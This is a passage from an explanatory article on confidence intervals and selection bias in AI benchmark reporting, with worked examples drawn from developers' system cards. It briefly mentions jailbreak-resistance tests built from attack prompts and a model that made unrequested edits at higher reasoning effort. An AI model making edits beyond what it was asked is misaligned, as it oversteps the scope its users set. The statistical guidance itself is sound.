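A team that hasn't tested anything yet can still set aside unused items by splitting the benchmark. An ordinary interval from half the items is longer than a Bonferroni interval from all of them when there are fewer than nine candidates, and shorter when there are more than nine. Its coverage also holds for each particular winner.

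### What to state with the interval

Readers can't interpret the interval without knowing how the team arrived at it. A report should state:

- The target: the selected checkpoint's accuracy on similar questions, its accuracy on these questions only, or the average accuracy of the whole selection procedure.
- The baseline, with its version and settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than those tested at launch.
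- The number and kind of candidates, including abandoned checkpoints, prompts and settings.
- The selection rule, including how the team broke ties and whether it would have published a gain that was not significant.
- The selection items and the reporting items, with the number of each, any overlap, and any groups of related questions.
- The training seeds, which are the numbers that set the random choices in each training run. Readers need to know how many runs the team made and whether it picked the best one.
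- The interval method and its nominal coverage. When NIST compared three methods on GPQA-Diamond, the estimated accuracies were similar but the intervals differed in width. The narrowest came from a regression model that needs extra assumptions about the questions.

### Variation between training runs

The standard error of a paired gain describes how the gain would vary if the team tested the same two models on other items, not how it would vary if the team trained the models again. A new seed changes the order of the training examples and other random choices, which produces a model with a different true accuracy. The item scores of a single model contain no information about how much accuracy varies between seeds.

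A customer who will use the released model doesn't need to allow for this, because nobody will retrain it. The variation matters when a team claims that its training method is better. With one run of each method, the standard error for that claim is

SE(method gain) = √( SE(gain)² + σ_new² + σ_base² )

where each σ is the standard deviation of true accuracy across training runs. In the 500-item example, SE(gain) is 1.39 points. If both σ values are 1 point, the total is 1.98 points, and the 95% interval should extend 3.9 points to each side instead of 2.7. The shorter interval would contain the method's true gain only 83% of the time, even with no selection.

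More test items reduce only the first term. Even with unlimited items, the interval would extend 2.8 points if the team ran each method once. Five runs of each would bring that down to 1.2 points if the team knew σ. A team that has to estimate σ from a few runs needs a multiplier larger than 1.96, about 2.8 with three runs of each method.

The unit of resampling should match the claim. Chang and colleagues wanted to generalize across models and training settings, so they resampled whole configurations and kept each configuration's seeds together. For their 12 new commonsense runs, they also resampled configurations and test questions jointly, which didn't change their conclusions.

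### One gain, written up twice

Suppose the best of the ten checkpoints scores 3.5 points higher than the baseline on the same 500 items. The naive interval runs from 0.8 to 6.2 and excludes zero. If the team had named this checkpoint before testing, it could write:

> We chose this checkpoint before testing it. On 500 items it scored 3.5 points higher than the baseline (95% paired interval 0.8 to 6.2). The interval accounts for the choice of test items but not for differences between training runs.

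The team actually chose the checkpoint by its score, so if it prints the naive interval, it has to add a warning:

> We tested ten checkpoints on 500 items and chose the one with the highest score, which beat the baseline by 3.5 points on the same items. The interval from 0.8 to 6.2 does not account for that choice, so its coverage may be well below 95%. If the ten checkpoints were equally good, choosing the one with the highest score would overstate the gain by about 1.5 points on average.

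The Bonferroni interval for ten candidates runs from −0.4 to 7.4 and includes zero. This version is better for publication, because its 95% is accurate or slightly cautious:

> We tested ten checkpoints on 500 items and chose the highest scorer. It beat the baseline by 3.5 points on the same items, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 7.4 after a Bonferroni correction for ten candidates. We can't rule out that the true gain is zero. The interval does not account for differences between training runs.

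The team could test both models on new items to find out whether the gain is real. For an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero, the team would need about 600 items if the true gain is 3.5 points and about 1,900 if it is 2 points.

The team may be tempted to change the method instead, because that would take less work. The simultaneous interval that uses the correlation runs from −0.3 to 7.3 points, so it still includes zero. A one-sided 95% lower bound, also corrected for ten candidates, is 0.1 points, but the team could fairly use it to claim an improvement only if it had planned to report a lower bound before seeing the scores.

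### What official guidance recommends

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance that deals with selection mainly by splitting the data. The guidance suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score.

On a 500-item benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 items for the final score, and the interval for the gain in the example would extend 5.0 to 6.1 points to each side. The team probably could not confirm a 3.5-point gain. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more, so a team choosing among nearly tied checkpoints can reasonably reserve more items for the final score.

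The Network also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and to label each log as a debugging, development or final test run. With those records, a team can count its candidates correctly if it later needs a Bonferroni interval.

In January 2026, the US agency NIST released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until the end of March. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft names two sources of variation, the randomness of a model's answers and the choice of test items. It also warns that the analysis may not account for prompt format or the conditions in which a model works. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to run each task several times and report how much the results vary. That would measure the randomness of one model's answers,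 but a claim about a training method would still need several training runs.

### Error bars in two system cards

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, states that all its capability results come from the final snapshot. Using the final snapshot avoids picking the best checkpoint for each benchmark, as long as scores on those benchmarks didn't decide when training ended. Most scores in the summary table are averages of five trials. The table gives no intervals, but some of the detailed results have error bars.

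Two of those error bars seem to apply to different kinds of claim. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, Anthropic ran 10 or 15 trials per task and gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. The simple formula gives almost exactly that if every trial counts as a separate item. For a claim about new tasks, this would be right only if a model were about equally likely to solve each task. On Terminal-Bench-Science, with 70 tasks and a similar number of trials, the standard error is 3.5 to 4.5 points. Anthropic explains that any given model solves two-thirds of these tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. The larger standard error suits a claim about similar tasks, and the smaller one is closer to the right size for a claim about those 66 tasks alone.

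The card also contains a selected score. On FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks, Anthropic quotes Fable 5.1's result at medium reasoning effort, where it peaks at 63.6%. If five effort levels were equally good and their scores had a correlation of 0.8, picking the best would overstate the score by about 2 points on average. The actual overstatement is probably smaller, because Anthropic found a real cause for the decline at higher effort. The model made more unrequested edits, which the benchmark counts as failures. The card plots the score at every effort level, so readers can judge the choice.

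OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model. Here the selection affects the test items, because attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expects lower scores for those models. If a test contained only prompts that had defeated the old model, a new model could only match or beat it, even if it were no safer on other prompts. An ordinary interval for the gain doesn't account for this selection, so the result is better evidence of resistance to those attacks than of the size of the improvement in general.

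### Checking a gain from outside

An outside reader often knows only the two scores and the number of items. That is enough to limit how much selection could have added on average. The winner's error can't be larger than the largest error among all the candidates, so exact ties are the worst case:

average overstatement ≤ √( p(1 − p) / n ) × √(1 − r) × m_K

As before, m_K is the expected value of the largest of K independent standard normal errors. The next table gives the limit in points for a score near 60% on 500 items.

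| Candidates | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

These figures halve for 2,000 items and double for 125. A correlation of 0.8 is a reasonable guess between late checkpoints of one run, and 0.5 between less closely related models. The limits also apply to a gain over a baseline that was not itself selected.

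A particular winner may have been luckier than average, so the reader also needs to know how many candidates would make the gain inconclusive. This adapts Yang and Chen's limit on hidden variants to two-sided Bonferroni intervals:

largest K = 0.05 / ( 2 × [1 − Φ(gain / SE of the gain)] )

If the team publishes the paired standard error of 1.39 points, a reader can check that the interval for the 3.5-point gain excludes zero with up to four candidates. Without it, the reader can use Wang's rule of thumb that the standard error of a gain is about the same as the standard error of one score. A more cautious reader can treat the two scores as independent, which gives a larger standard error. The next table shows the smallest gain on 500 items, in points, for which the interval excludes zero.

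| Candidates | Rule of thumb | Scores treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.9 | 12.6 |

A gain of 13 points on a benchmark of this size is therefore too large for selection among even 1,000 candidates to explain.

Anthropic's system card reports Terminal-Bench-Science scores of 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 5, a gain of 23.6 points. Even if both standard errors are 4.5 points and the scores are independent, the confidence interval for the gain would still exclude zero after correcting for a choice among roughly 240 candidates. Selection could still have inflated the gain, by about 3 points on average if Fable 5.1 was the top scorer among ten equally good candidates whose scores had a correlation of 0.8.

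On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 problems, Fable 5.1 beat the earlier Claude Fable 5 by 2.5 points. The rule of thumb puts the interval at about 3.5 points either side of that gain, so it includes zero even with a single candidate.

The conclusion for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, depends on information that the card doesn't give. Without tools, the new model scored 60.9% and its predecessor 57.8%. By the rule of thumb, the interval for the 3.1-point gain excludes zero with up to about 30 candidates, but if the scores are treated as independent, it excludes zero only if there was a single candidate. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the paired standard error, a single number that reveals none of the questions.
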